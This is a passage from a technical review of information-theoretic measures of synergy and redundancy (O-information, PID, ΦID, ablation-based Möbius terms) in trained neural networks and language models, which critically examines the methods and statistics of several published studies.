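A search over billions of groups also finds extreme scores that arise by chance. Suppose that all 4,096 neurons are independent, and a researcher scores every triple with ten bins and 10,000 samples. The average score is −0.053 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.003, and the lowest of the 11.4 billion scores will be around −0.072 bits. Subtracting the average bias leaves that triple with 0.019 bits of apparent synergy, about seven standard deviations more than expected for a triple chosen in advance.

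Shuffling that one triple does not solve the problem, because it does not account for the billions of others that the search rejected. The usual correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.05 divided by 11.4 billion. Estimating a p-value that small by counting shuffles would take about 230 billion shuffles for each triple.

Splitting the data takes far less computation. The researcher searches one part, keeps the best 100 groups, and scores only those on the other part. A triple selected by chance will score about −0.053 bits on the held-out part, while a real interaction should keep most of its score. Testing 100 groups requires a p-value of 0.0005, which takes about 2,000 shuffles per group. The held-out score is also the one to report as the strength of the interaction, because the search score is too extreme on average.

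If there is too little data to split, the researcher can repeat the entire search on shuffled data and compare the best scores. If the best group in the real data scores higher than the best group from each of 19 additional searches on shuffled data, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20.

In a language model, the search data and the held-out data should come from different documents, or a chance pattern caused by one document's topic can appear in both. The bins, the group size and the measure must also stay as they were in the search, because adjusting them on the held-out data would start a new search. Finally, several confirmed groups may reflect the same interaction. If one member of a real triple has ten near-copies elsewhere in the layer, the same interaction will appear in eleven triples.

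## Measurements in small trained networks

Between 2022 and 2024, three groups of researchers measured synergy and redundancy in trained networks small enough to score every pair of neurons in a layer, and sometimes every group. Ehrlich and colleagues describe one of a few earlier studies, in which Tax and colleagues (2017) decomposed the information in pairs of neurons in generative networks and found that the networks moved towards unique information late in training. Riedl and Rosas describe later applications to larger systems, including attention heads and expert modules in language models, and diffusion transformers, which generate images.

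### Synergy in digit classifiers

Clauw and colleagues (2022) trained 20 networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and reached at least 96% accuracy. They recorded each neuron's value before the ReLU function on the 10,000 test images, to avoid exact zeros. They then estimated the O-information of groups made up of several neurons from one layer and the digit label, using the Gaussian copula method. This method cannot detect interactions that leave no correlations, such as sign products.

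Clauw and colleagues scored every group of up to six neurons (each layer has 38,760 groups of exactly six) and built larger groups by greedy search. For each group size, they took the lowest score as the layer's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. Redundancy dominated in the first hidden layer and synergy in the last. They suggest that the first layer detects features that many digits share, such as edges, while the last detects features specific to a class. Because both measures are extremes, they describe a layer's most unusual groups, and typical groups may look different.

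The result also depends on how the digit labels were coded, which Clauw and colleagues do not state for O-information. They describe the labels as a single vector and say their method transforms every variable to a normal distribution, which suggests that they treated the digits 0 to 9 as ordered numbers. For single-neuron scores in the same paper, they used formulas designed for discrete targets.

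Treating digits as ordered numbers would distort the estimates. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to every 4 and weakly to everything else. It carries 0.47 bits about the class. But 4 lies near the middle of the range, so the neuron's activation has almost no correlation with the digit's numerical value, and the Gaussian copula method would give less than 0.001 bits. For a perfect detector of 9, it would give 0.09 bits. Swapping the labels 4 and 9 would swap the two estimates without any change to the network.

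The way the class label is coded can reverse the sign of O-information. For a layer with ten perfect detectors, one for each digit, the O-information of the ten neurons and the class is +1.4 bits if the class is treated as a category, so redundancy dominates. If the digits are treated as ordered numbers and the estimate is Gaussian, the score is −0.05 bits, so synergy slightly dominates. Perfect detectors are the clearest example of class-specific features, so a synergistic last layer is poor evidence for such features.

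Ordered labels could also explain the trend across layers. If training makes images of the same digit form a tight cluster in the last hidden layer, some weighted sum of the 20 neurons will come close to the digit's numerical value. The neurons and the label then resemble the additive readout from the earlier sections, in which O-information fell from −0.21 to −2.83 bits as the noise shrank. In the first layer, a weighted sum predicts the digit less well, so the score mostly reflects correlations among neurons that receive input from the same pixels. Repeating the analysis with the digits renumbered at random would be an easy check, because the trend should remain if it reflects a real property of the network.

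### What retraining can show

Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic neurons were important. They objected to plain ablation because it may lower accuracy only by creating inputs unlike those in training. They instead used the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network contains a smaller subnetwork that can match its accuracy when trained alone. They reset the most synergistic group of neurons in each layer to its initial weights and retrained it with the other neurons frozen. Accuracy fell less than it did with randomly chosen neurons. Neurons with the highest individual mutual information did about as well as the random ones.

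This is evidence that the chosen groups are useful, but it does not show that their neurons jointly encoded the digits before retraining. Retraining changes the weights, so the activations differ from those used to measure synergy, and the neurons may encode the digits differently. A group can also succeed because it has enough capacity and good starting weights.

The comparison also favours any method that considers neurons together. If several neurons detect the digit 0, a ranking by individual information may select all of them, while a method that scores whole groups can avoid duplicates. A stronger baseline would add neurons one at a time according to how much each improves an ordinary classifier that reads the whole group. This would also avoid duplicates without measuring synergy, so the case for O-information would be stronger if the synergistic groups still did better.

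### The disagreement over the last layers

Clauw and colleagues note that their finding seems to contradict the single-neuron study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger described in the first section. They summarize that study as finding redundant information in the last layers, and they take the contradiction as evidence that pairwise mutual information cannot measure synergy and redundancy properly.

But both findings can be true. The class has only 3.3 bits of entropy, while the ten perfect detectors carry 0.47 bits each, or 4.7 bits in total if counted separately. Much of that information must overlap, so a last layer with good detectors will contain redundancy. A search over thousands of groups may still find one with a negative score. The studies also used networks of different sizes, and Amjad and colleagues reduced each activation to one bit. Given these differences, the disagreement does not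 show that single-neuron scores were wrong.

### How many neurons it takes to read the class

Ehrlich and colleagues treated the label as a category and decomposed the information of whole layers with PID. They wanted to know how many neurons an observer must see at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the class. They call this average the representational complexity:

C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

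The sum runs over the parts of the decomposition. Π(α) is the information in part α, and m(α) is the size of the smallest group of neurons that can provide it. For the part {1}{23}, m is 1 because neuron 1 is enough, and for {12}{345} it is 2. C is 1 if single neurons provide all the information, and n if the observer always needs the whole layer.

PID requires a definition of redundancy, and Ehrlich and colleagues chose one based on shared exclusions. It measures what an observer would learn from being told only that at least one of the neurons has its actual activation. The table gives the complexity of several simple codes. All the values come from their paper except the one for on/off XOR, which follows from the same definition.

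| Code | Representational complexity |
|---|---|
| Four classes, one neuron for each | 1 |
| Four classes as a two-bit number, each bit copied in two neurons | 1.21 |
| Sixteen classes as a four-bit number, one neuron per bit | 1.67 |
| XOR of two on/off neurons | 1.42 |
| XOR of two neurons with eight levels each, split into low and high | 1.89 |
| Parity of three neurons with eight levels each, split into low and high | 2.83 |

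The four-bit number scores higher than the on/off XOR, even though an observer can read each of its bits from one neuron but can learn nothing about XOR that way. This happens because the chosen redundancy definition assigns 0.42 bits of synergy both to an XOR pair and to the separate-bits circuit, in which each neuron supplies half of the answer. With eight levels per neuron, the problem is smaller for XOR, whose score comes close to the expected value of 2. Even so, a complexity above 1 does not prove that any information requires two neurons.

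Ehrlich and colleagues trained 20 seven-layer networks to classify images of digits. Three successive hidden layers had only five neurons each, because a full decomposition is impractical for more than five sources. Each neuron could take only eight values (four in some experiments) during both training and analysis. The networks reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 95.1% on test images. Ten other networks classified small colour photographs from CIFAR10, with 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 68.9% on test images. The main analysis treated the training images as the whole population, which makes the probabilities exact but limits the results to those images.

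In the digit networks, complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. The photograph networks showed the same pattern after a plateau of about ten epochs (passes through the training data), and their complexity ended close to 1. Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether the hidden layers were only copying the output format, which has one neuron per class and therefore a complexity of exactly 1. They trained networks to output the class as a binary number instead, a format with a complexity of 1.46. Complexity rose briefly after about ten epochs, but then fell below 1.46 in the hidden layers.

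This is nearly the opposite of what Clauw and colleagues reported. They found that the last hidden layer is the most synergistic, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues found that an observer needs fewer neurons at a time in deeper layers. The measures are not equivalent, since C is an average over a whole layer and the O-information scores were extremes. The networks also differ in width, activation function and precision. But the result of Ehrlich and colleagues fits better with the goal of training a classifier, which is to make the class easy to read, and their method did not require putting the digits in numerical order.

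Their trend across layers depends on the measure, though. They compared their measure with an alternative from Reing and colleagues, which needs no definition of redundancy and calculates how much uncertainty about the class falls, on average, when an observer sees k neurons instead of k − 1. The average number of neurons by this measure fell only in the first epochs and showed no consistent order across layers. A common estimate of the number of dimensions that the activations occupy also fell with training overall, again with no consistent order across layers.

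Ehrlich and colleagues also cite earlier work by Alain and Bengio, who trained linear probes on the layers of a network and found signs of simpler representations in deeper layers. An ordinary method could therefore detect the broad trend. PID might also identify which groups of neurons hold the information, but an average such as C does not.

Complexity was somewhat higher on test images than on training images late in training. The gap became much larger when the researchers assigned the labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them. Complexity peaked at around epoch 200 as training accuracy rose, then fell on the training images but stayed high on the test images. The researchers suggest this as a way to study overfitting but draw no firm conclusion.

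### Layers wider than five neurons

For a ten-neuron layer, Ehrlich and colleagues first drew random samples of five neurons, using 26 samples in each of 20 networks. Complexity again fell during training, but varied widely from sample to sample. They consider this method unsuitable because it misses any information that requires more than five neurons, and it can mistake information for synergy when a neuron outside the sample carries it alone. For example, two sampled neurons may jointly encode whether a digit is even while a third, unsampled neuron encodes this directly.

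They prefer to merge neurons into blocks and treat each block as one source. They prove that if every block contains d neurons, the true complexity lies between the block complexity and d times that value. They split the ten-neuron layer into five pairs, so a block complexity of 1.2 would put the true value between 1.2 and 2.4. If a layer of 100 neurons were split into five blocks of 20, the same block complexity would put the true value between 1.2 and 24. The researchers acknowledge that the bounds become too loose to be useful for large networks.

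### Combining inputs and learning several tasks

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network becomes more synergistic when its task requires it to combine information. The journal version (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) has the same title but uses 20 networks in most settings instead of 10. The networks had one or two hidden layers of ten neurons. The sources were pairs of neurons in one layer and the target was the whole next layer, so the scores describe what neurons pass on and do not directly measure information about a label.

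The researchers divided each pair's synergy by the pair's total information about the next layer, then averaged the result over pairs. They used minimum mutual information and checked the results with I_min. In most experiments they sorted activations into three bins, but for the recurrent networks described below they used the Gaussian copula method.

The simplest networks had to copy one of two input bits or compute the XOR of both. Proca and colleagues trained some of them with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks (P < 0.001). We would expect this if the network keeps spare copies of important information, and it suggests that the measure responds to a known cause.

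They then ranked the neurons in each layer by their average synergy with the others and removed them one by one, starting from the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more harm, especially in the XOR networks, with P-values from below 0.05 to below 0.0001. After training with dropout, the copying networks could lose more than half of their neurons before this order of removal reduced their performance, but the XOR networks remained sensitive. The researchers report significance levels for these differences but show their sizes only in plots.

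Inactive neurons could be a simpler explanation for much of the lesion result. A ReLU neuron that never fires has no synergy with any other neuron, and removing it does no harm. Such neurons would rank lowest by synergy, but they would also rank lowest by activity, individual information or the effect of ablating each neuron alone. A better test would compare synergistic and non-synergistic neurons that carry the same amount of individual information.

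Nor does an XOR task require synergy among the hidden neurons. Two small ReLU networks can both compute XOR exactly:

- In the first, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂.
- In the second, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is h₁ + h₂.

In the first network, h₁ is 1 exactly when the output is 1, so it alone carries the full bit about the output and the pair has no synergy. In the second network, each neuron carries 0.31 bits about the output, and the synergy under minimum mutual information is 0.69 bits, even though the output only adds the two activations. Both networks perform the same task, so the difference in synergy comes from how each one solves it.

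### More sources, more synergy

In a second experiment, agents in a simulated 3D environment chose to move forwards or backwards to find a reward. The barriers around an agent encoded bits, with a wall for 0 and a cardboard box for 1, and the correct direction was the XOR of the bits. Synergy increased between the end of two-bit training and the end of three-bit training (P < 0.01), even though the agents did not learn the three-bit task perfectly. Lengthening the platform, which made the task longer without adding a bit, produced no significant increase. This control separated the effect of further training from that of having to combine another input. The synergy score covers only pairs of neurons, so it cannot show whether the agents used a three-neuron code.

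In the third experiment, Proca and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, to judge which of two signals was stronger. The signals arrived through one of two sets of inputs, called modalities, and in some tasks the network had to ignore signals in the other modality. They trained each network on two tasks, either one after the other or mixed together. When the tasks used different modalities, mixed training gave higher accuracy and more synergy than sequential training, which made networks partly forget the first task. When the tasks shared a modality, the two kinds of training gave similar results. Among networks with mixed training, those whose tasks used different modalities had more synergy than those whose tasks shared one (P < 0.0001, n = 60).

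The researchers conclude that networks use synergy to combine modalities and to learn flexibly. They think a network that assigns separate neurons to separate tasks would use unique information instead. But their measure, minimum mutual information, often cannot distinguish these arrangements. If one neuron carries information about one modality and another carries an equal amount about the other, the measure gives zero unique information and divides the total equally between redundancy and synergy, as in the separate-bits circuit. Specialised neurons could therefore produce the reported increase.

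Checking with I_min does not help, because I_min treats the separate-bits circuit in the same way. Proca and colleagues say that neither definition has a meaningful operational interpretation, and that they chose them partly because they are practical to calculate and partly because brain researchers had used them. Bertschinger's definition finds no synergy in the separate-bits circuit, so repeating the experiment with it would test Proca and colleagues' interpretation. The target is also a problem, because each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum, and minimum mutual information classed 0.50 of 0.79 bits as synergy in the additive readout.

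### Synergy before and during grokking

Some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo looked for a warning of grokking in the hidden neurons. Their networks learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 97 (addition modulo 97). The researchers trained them on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs, with five random starts per setting.

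The hidden layer had 250 ReLU neurons. The researchers merged neurons with similar activations into ten clusters, then used the Gaussian copula method to score every combination of two to ten clusters. As before, they took the lowest O-information as synergy and the highest as redundancy. This time they left out the label, so the scores describe relations among the clusters rather than information about the sum.

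Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, strongly affected the results. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose early, fell during what the researchers call a divergent phase, and then rose rapidly again. Test accuracy improved in the next phase, while synergy fell and redundancy rose. With a weight decay of 2.0, synergy had a single, larger peak, and the divergent phase did not occur. In both cases, synergy rose before the network generalised and fell as it did so.

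Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy predicts whether a network will grok. With weight decay of 10 or 50, synergy was lower and the networks never generalised. They found a similar contrast when they varied the size of the initial weights. However, they tested only a few settings, and they say they need more models and statistical tests to check the prediction. They also plot synergy beside the loss, but don't test whether it predicts grokking earlier or more reliably than simpler measures, such as the size of the weights. A fair test would be to define a peak in advance and use it to predict the outcome of new training runs.

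They also trained the most synergistic subnetworks separately, with all other neurons set to zero. With a weight decay of 2.0, the subnetwork generalised in fewer epochs than the full network, but its advantage over the subnetwork made of the remaining neurons was not large. The researchers call the evidence for a causal role preliminary, which seems right. This evidence has the same weakness as the 2022 retraining test.

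Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking*, studied tensor networks, which replace one large table of weights with a chain of small ones. The technique comes from quantum physics but also runs on ordinary computers. One model sorted 6 × 6 pixel images into dresses, sneakers and bags, and another sorted satellite measurements into cropland, olive trees and grapevines. They used the nearest-neighbour method to estimate O-information among each model's three output scores, so their result does not concern hidden neurons.

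Generalisation accompanied a change from synergy (negative O-information) to redundancy (positive O-information). In the clothing model, O-information started strongly negative and jumped above zero around the eighth or ninth sweep (a pass of updates along the chain and back), at about the same time as accuracy improved. In the satellite model, O-information rose around sweep 46 but remained negative, and accuracy on new data stayed low.

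Pomarico and colleagues also noticed a moderate peak one sweep before each jump in both models. Because one of those models generalised poorly, the peak cannot by itself predict generalisation. The clothing model is an imperfect example of grokking. Its training accuracy levelled off near 70%, so it never fully memorised its examples, and it correctly classified fewer than 10% of the bags in the test set.

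They describe redundancy among the output scores as a signature of successful learning, but an ideal classifier's scores would not be redundant. If the three classes are equally common and the model always gives the correct class a score of 1 and the others 0, the O-information of the scores is −0.42 bits. One score does not always determine the other two, but any two determine the third. Small independent errors in the scores would hardly change this value. The positive O-information in the clothing model must therefore come from something other than accurate classification, such as errors shared by its three outputs.

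## Measurements in large language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (January 2026) applied these ideas to much larger networks and reported that several language models have a "synergistic core" in their middle layers. They studied attention heads and, in one model, expert modules, rather than individual neurons. They measured synergy between pairs of these components over time, using a relative of PID.

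### Attention heads and experts as components

A language model processes text as a series of tokens. For the current token, an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector for each token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The researchers reduced this output to one number per step:

a(t) = ‖softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V‖₂.

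Here q is the query, K and V hold the keys and values, d is the number of entries in the query, and softmax produces the weights. The outer bars stand for the L2 norm, the length of the output vector.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used attention heads as components in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts as components in DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat. Experts are the many small networks that replace a single large one in a mixture-of-experts model. A router activates only a few of them for each token.

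The researchers wrote about ten prompts in each of six categories, ranging from correcting grammar ("He go to school every day") to writing dialogues that require empathy. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt, so every head produced a series of 100 lengths for each response.

The L2 norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. Suppose a head outputs a vector v after a singular noun and −v after a plural one. The next layer could easily distinguish the two, but both vectors have the same length, so the recorded activation would carry no information about grammatical number. The formula also measures the output before the model applies the head's output weights, so a long vector need not have a large effect on the rest of the network. The researchers acknowledge that the L2 norm is a simplification. In a mixture-of-experts model, if the recording counts a skipped expert as zero,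 much of that expert's series will reflect the router's choices.

### A decomposition over time

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), the subject of *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), extends PID to targets that have several parts. For two heads, it decomposes

I(X₁(t), X₂(t); X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1)),

the information that their present activations carry about their next ones. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) describes ΦID as the product of two PIDs, one for the sources and one for the targets. Each PID has four parts, so ΦID has 16. One of them, in an example from *DIPHINE* (2026), is Red→Syn, the information that either head provides now but that an observer can later read only from both heads together.

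Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of the 16 parts, following earlier research on the human brain. Persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) is information available only from both heads together, both at the current token and at the next. Persistent redundancy (Red→Red) is information that each head provides on its own at both times. They calculated these for every pair of heads, then combined each head's pair scores to rank it from redundant to synergistic.

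The target here is the heads' own next activations, not the correct answer or the topic of the text, so two heads could have high persistent synergy without carrying any information about a task. The researchers note that time in a transformer can be interpreted in several ways, and they chose one step per generated token. But the computation for each token runs from layer to layer, so their measure does not follow the most direct route by which one head affects another.

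### Synergy in the middle layers

In the models they tested, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones, for both heads and experts. Randomly initialised networks did not show this pattern. In public checkpoints from Pythia-1B's training, the pattern was absent early on and developed later. The architecture alone therefore does not produce it. The researchers compare the pattern to the human brain, where redundancy is higher in sensory and motor areas and synergy is higher in association areas, which combine information from other areas.

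How to interpret the pattern depends on the definition of redundancy. The study's methods section gives the formula for I_min when it introduces PID, but does not specify which definition the researchers used for the time-lagged scores or how they estimated information from continuous lengths. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used minimum mutual information, and Rosas co-wrote both papers.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which also applies ΦID to pairs of attention heads, gives this definition for two time steps. The redundancy between a list of sources and a list of targets is the smallest mutual information between any source and any target. The table shows the resulting values, in bits, for three simple pairs of heads in which each head holds one fair bit.

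| Pair of heads | Information about the next step | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the same bit and keep it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each bit changes at random, but their XOR stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each keeps its own independent bit | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows give the desired results. In the third, the two heads are unrelated, and an observer could predict each head's next value from that head alone, yet this pair gets the highest synergy score.

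To see where the 2 bits come from, let S be the information that the two present values give together minus what the better single one gives. Persistent synergy is then

Syn→Syn = S(both futures) − S(future of head 1) − S(future of head 2) + S(what the futures share).

For two independent bits, S(both futures) is 2 − 1 = 1. The two middle terms are each 1 − 1 = 0, because each head predicts its own future perfectly. For the last term, the present pair gives 1 bit about each head's future, and the definition treats these as the same bit. Neither head alone gives information about both futures, so this term is 1 − 0 = 1. The total is therefore 2 bits. The 16 parts still add up to the correct 2 bits, but only because four of them are −1.

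This is a stronger form of the separate-bits problem from the earlier sections, and it also occurs with continuous activations. If two heads have independent Gaussian lengths, and each length has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value, then each carries 1.2 bits about its own next value and the pair's persistent synergy is 2.4 bits. With a correlation of 0.5, the persistent synergy is 0.4 bits.

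A head could therefore rank as synergistic because the length of its output changes slowly and independently of other heads. Training might produce more such heads in the middle layers, so the absence of the pattern in untrained networks does not rule out this explanation. How much this effect contributes to the published ranks is unknown. Riedl and Rosas recommend testing any PID pipeline on a pair with only unique information, because minimum mutual information and Bertschinger's definition give different answers for such a pair.

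A simple control, like the earlier swap of sequences between documents, would pair one head's series from one response with another head's series from a different response. The synergy of the XOR pair would drop to zero, but the synergy of two independent, persistent heads would stay the same. Riedl and Rosas say that such pairwise ranks need a null model. For time series, they advise shuffling the data in blocks and reporting at least one other time lag.

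### Removing synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then removed heads one after another, in order from most to least synergistic or in random order. For each prompt, they gave the ablated model the text that the intact model had generated and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every token. Because both models receive the same text, an early difference cannot grow by changing the text that follows.

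The model's behaviour changed more when the synergistic heads were removed first. Disrupting the most synergistic quarter of the heads also did more damage, and the researchers report that it disproportionately harmed mathematical reasoning. These results show that the ranking identifies heads the models need, but not that synergy is the reason they are needed.

Synergistic heads may instead matter more because of their location. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while randomly chosen ones come from all layers, and the methods section describes no control that matches heads by layer. The paper cites conflicting evidence about the middle layers. In some studies, models could skip these layers with little loss, while others found that they hold richer representations than the outer layers. A better test would compare synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer,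 with similar output lengths, so that position could not explain any difference.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) includes one comparison within a layer, which uses a different method to find groups of heads. Xu recorded how sharply each head focused its attention, split each head's values at the median, fitted a model with only pairwise couplings, and clustered the heads. In the language model OLMo 1B, removing a group of five first-layer heads raised the loss by 1.85. Removing five random heads from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69 over five draws, so the group's effect was about 1.8 standard deviations above the random average. However, the intact model answered only 1% of these examples correctly, so the result is weak evidence about how the heads support a working skill.

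Xu also clustered the heads in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B, separately for inputs that the router treated similarly. The clusters matched known types of head better than chance, by about three standard deviations, but removing the chosen group improved the model's predictions. A real statistical relation among activations is therefore not enough to show that a model depends on the group.

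### Training synergistic heads

The strongest quantitative results in the synergistic-core study come from fine-tuning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only the synergistic core, the redundant core, or a random subset of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each problem several times (eight in this case) and learns to favour the better attempts. They ran each condition five times, training for 5,000 steps per run on problems from the MATH dataset.

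Training the synergistic core gave the best results, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of about 1.4 against the random subset and 5.0 against the redundant core. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation across runs, corrected for small samples. It does not measure how many more problems the model solved, because a small gain can give a large g if it is very consistent across runs.

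With five runs per condition, g = 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 2.7. The advantage over random training could therefore be very small or very large. There is much stronger evidence for the advantage over the redundant core, but the redundant heads are mostly in the early and late layers, so this result may only show that training the middle layers works better.

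The choice of checkpoint adds some uncertainty. The researchers tested each run on the MATH benchmark at six points between steps 2,500 and 5,000 and reported the best score. This raises the scores in every condition, especially where accuracy fluctuates most. If the six scores varied independently around the same average, the best would be about 1.3 standard deviations above it. Choosing the checkpoint on separate problems would avoid this bias.

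Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, the three conditions did not differ significantly. Riedl and Rosas suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning to "unlock" them. The null result supports this idea only weakly, because with five runs per condition, a true effect of 1.4 would reach significance only about half the time. They also note that they tested only fine-tuning, so they do not know whether training the synergistic core would help during pretraining.

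### Larger groups of heads

The synergistic-core study scored pairs of heads, so it could not detect information encoded in the parity of three heads. Riedl and Rosas accept this limit, writing that the study's claims concern the density of pairwise (order-2) synergy, not the full set of higher-order interactions, and describing pairwise ranks as "blind to high-order" structure. They also warn that synergy in recorded data is not the same as synergy under intervention. Their comments come from within the project, so they are not an independent critique.

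Extending ΦID to three heads would be awkward because the decomposition would have 18 × 18 = 324 parts. O-information would be easier to use. A model with 300 heads has about 4.5 million triples, few enough to score them all with the Gaussian copula method, though that method would miss parity.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scored triples of attention heads in early layers of the language models GPT-2 and BERT. It uses Harsanyi dividends, a game-theoretic measure of what a group adds beyond its smaller subgroups. Under the paper's approximation, the dividend of a pair is its mutual information. The dividends of triples were negative, which the paper interprets as redundancy. This interpretation agrees with O-information if the value of a group is its total correlation, because the dividend of a triple is then exactly the negative of its O-information.

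However, the paper reports one set of nearly identical dividends, at 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. An estimator would give this value as the mutual information for every pair if it had 500 inputs and treated every activation as unique, as in the lookup-table example from the section on estimation. Every triple would then have a dividend of −6.215 and look redundant, whatever the heads encoded. If this happened, the negative triples are not evidence of redundancy.

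As of October 2026, the synergistic-core study seems to have had no independent replication or detailed critique. The closest follow-up is *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, which uses the same two parts of ΦID to rank heads for ablation.

### Individual neurons

No study seems to have applied PID, ΦID or O-information to individual neurons in a large language model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues left out the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which contain these neurons and may store much of a model's factual knowledge. They suggest studying these layers in future work.

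The closest study, *Hedonic Neurons* (2025), measures synergy by intervention. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to score how well a document matches a search query. They gave each pair of neurons a score based on ablation, which here means returning a neuron to its weights from before fine-tuning, and assembled groups in which neurons have strong partners. To save time, they estimated the pair scores from second derivatives of the output.

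On the task of ranking documents by relevance, removing one of these groups lowered a standard ranking score by 0.14 to 0.17. Removing a group found by ordinary clustering lowered it by 0.03 or 0.04, and removing a random group from the same range of sizes lowered it by 0.01 or 0.02. Chowdhury and colleagues also built groups without ablation, from pairs of neurons whose activations correlate but whose output weights point in different directions. Removing one of these groups lowered the score by 0.09 or 0.10. Activations and weights thus helped find important groups, but ablation scores worked better.

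What kind of interaction these groups contain is less clear. As printed, the score for neurons i and j is the average of

−[f(without i and j) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(intact)],

where f is the model's output score. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret positive values as synergy and negative values as redundancy. For an AND pair, f is 1 when the pair is intact and 0 in the other three cases, so the score is −1. For an OR pair, f is 0 only when both neurons are missing, so the score is −(0 − 1 − 1 + 1) = +1. The formula therefore labels backups as synergistic and neurons that need each other as redundant. If the researchers used the formula as printed, many of their groups may consist of neurons that can replace one another, which would fit with the large damage from removing a whole group. The minus sign could also be a misprint.

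The scores cover only pairs of neurons, even though the groups are often larger. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the scores leave out higher-order interactions.

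## Interactions found by ablating several components together

*Hedonic Neurons* scored pairs of neurons by removing them together, and the same calculation works for groups of any size. It only requires running the network with different sets of components removed, not estimating probabilities.

### Separating singles, pairs and larger groups

Take a group of components and let v(S) be the network's performance when the experimenter keeps only the components in the set S and ablates the rest of the group. With the whole group removed, performance is v(∅). Restoring component 1 alone then gains

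m(1) = v(1) − v(∅).

The interaction of a pair is the gain from restoring both components, minus the two separate gains:

m(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅).

For a triple, one also subtracts the pair interactions, which leaves

m(1,2,3) = v(1,2,3) − v(1,2) − v(1,3) − v(2,3) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅).

The general formula is

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) v(S),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of T, and |T| is the number of components in T. This is the principle of inclusion and exclusion, and mathematicians call the result the Möbius transform of v. In game theory, v(S) is what a coalition of players can earn, and the terms are the Harsanyi dividends mentioned in the previous section. Adding up the terms for T and all its subsets gives v(T) again, so the terms contain exactly the same information as the original measurements.

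The table gives the terms for the toy circuits. As before, performance is the output for the first three circuits and accuracy for parity.

| Circuit | Each component | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 0 | +1 | – |
| Either suffices (OR) | +1 | −1 | – |
| Three-way backup | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Three-neuron parity | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

For parity, the entire gain appears in the third-order term. A relay, in which three neurons pass on an answer that has already been computed, has the same terms because its accuracy also stays at 50% until all three neurons are present. So if the terms for single neurons and pairs are zero, a positive third-order term shows that the output requires all three neurons, but not that they encode the answer jointly.

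These terms describe what happens when a component returns to a group that is otherwise missing. The Shapley interaction index instead averages over contexts. For a pair, it computes

Δ(C) = v(C and both) − v(C and 1) − v(C and 2) + v(C)

for every set C of other components, and gives each size of C the same total weight. For two of the parity neurons, Δ is 0 when the third is missing and 0.5 when it is present, so the index is 0.25. For two neurons of the three-way backup, the values are −1 and 0, and the index is −0.5.

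Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that pair scores can misrepresent three-way XOR, where the effect exists only among all three components. The Shapley index wrongly assigns this effect to pairs. Other indices, such as Shapley–Taylor, keep the orders separate and give every pair a score of zero, so a list of pair scores misses the effect. They conclude that one signed number per pair is not enough. The proof is a good argument against stopping at pairs, but the third-order Möbius term does detect the interaction.

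Their experiments support the proof less than the headline figure suggests. The total of their own scores was up to 411 times as large as the usual pair index. But several of the usual indices should be zero, and dividing by a number close to zero makes almost any score look large. The Shapley interaction index should be +0.25 or −0.25 depending on the input, but it produced nearly the same ratio, perhaps because positive and negative values cancelled when averaged.

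### The cost of testing every subset

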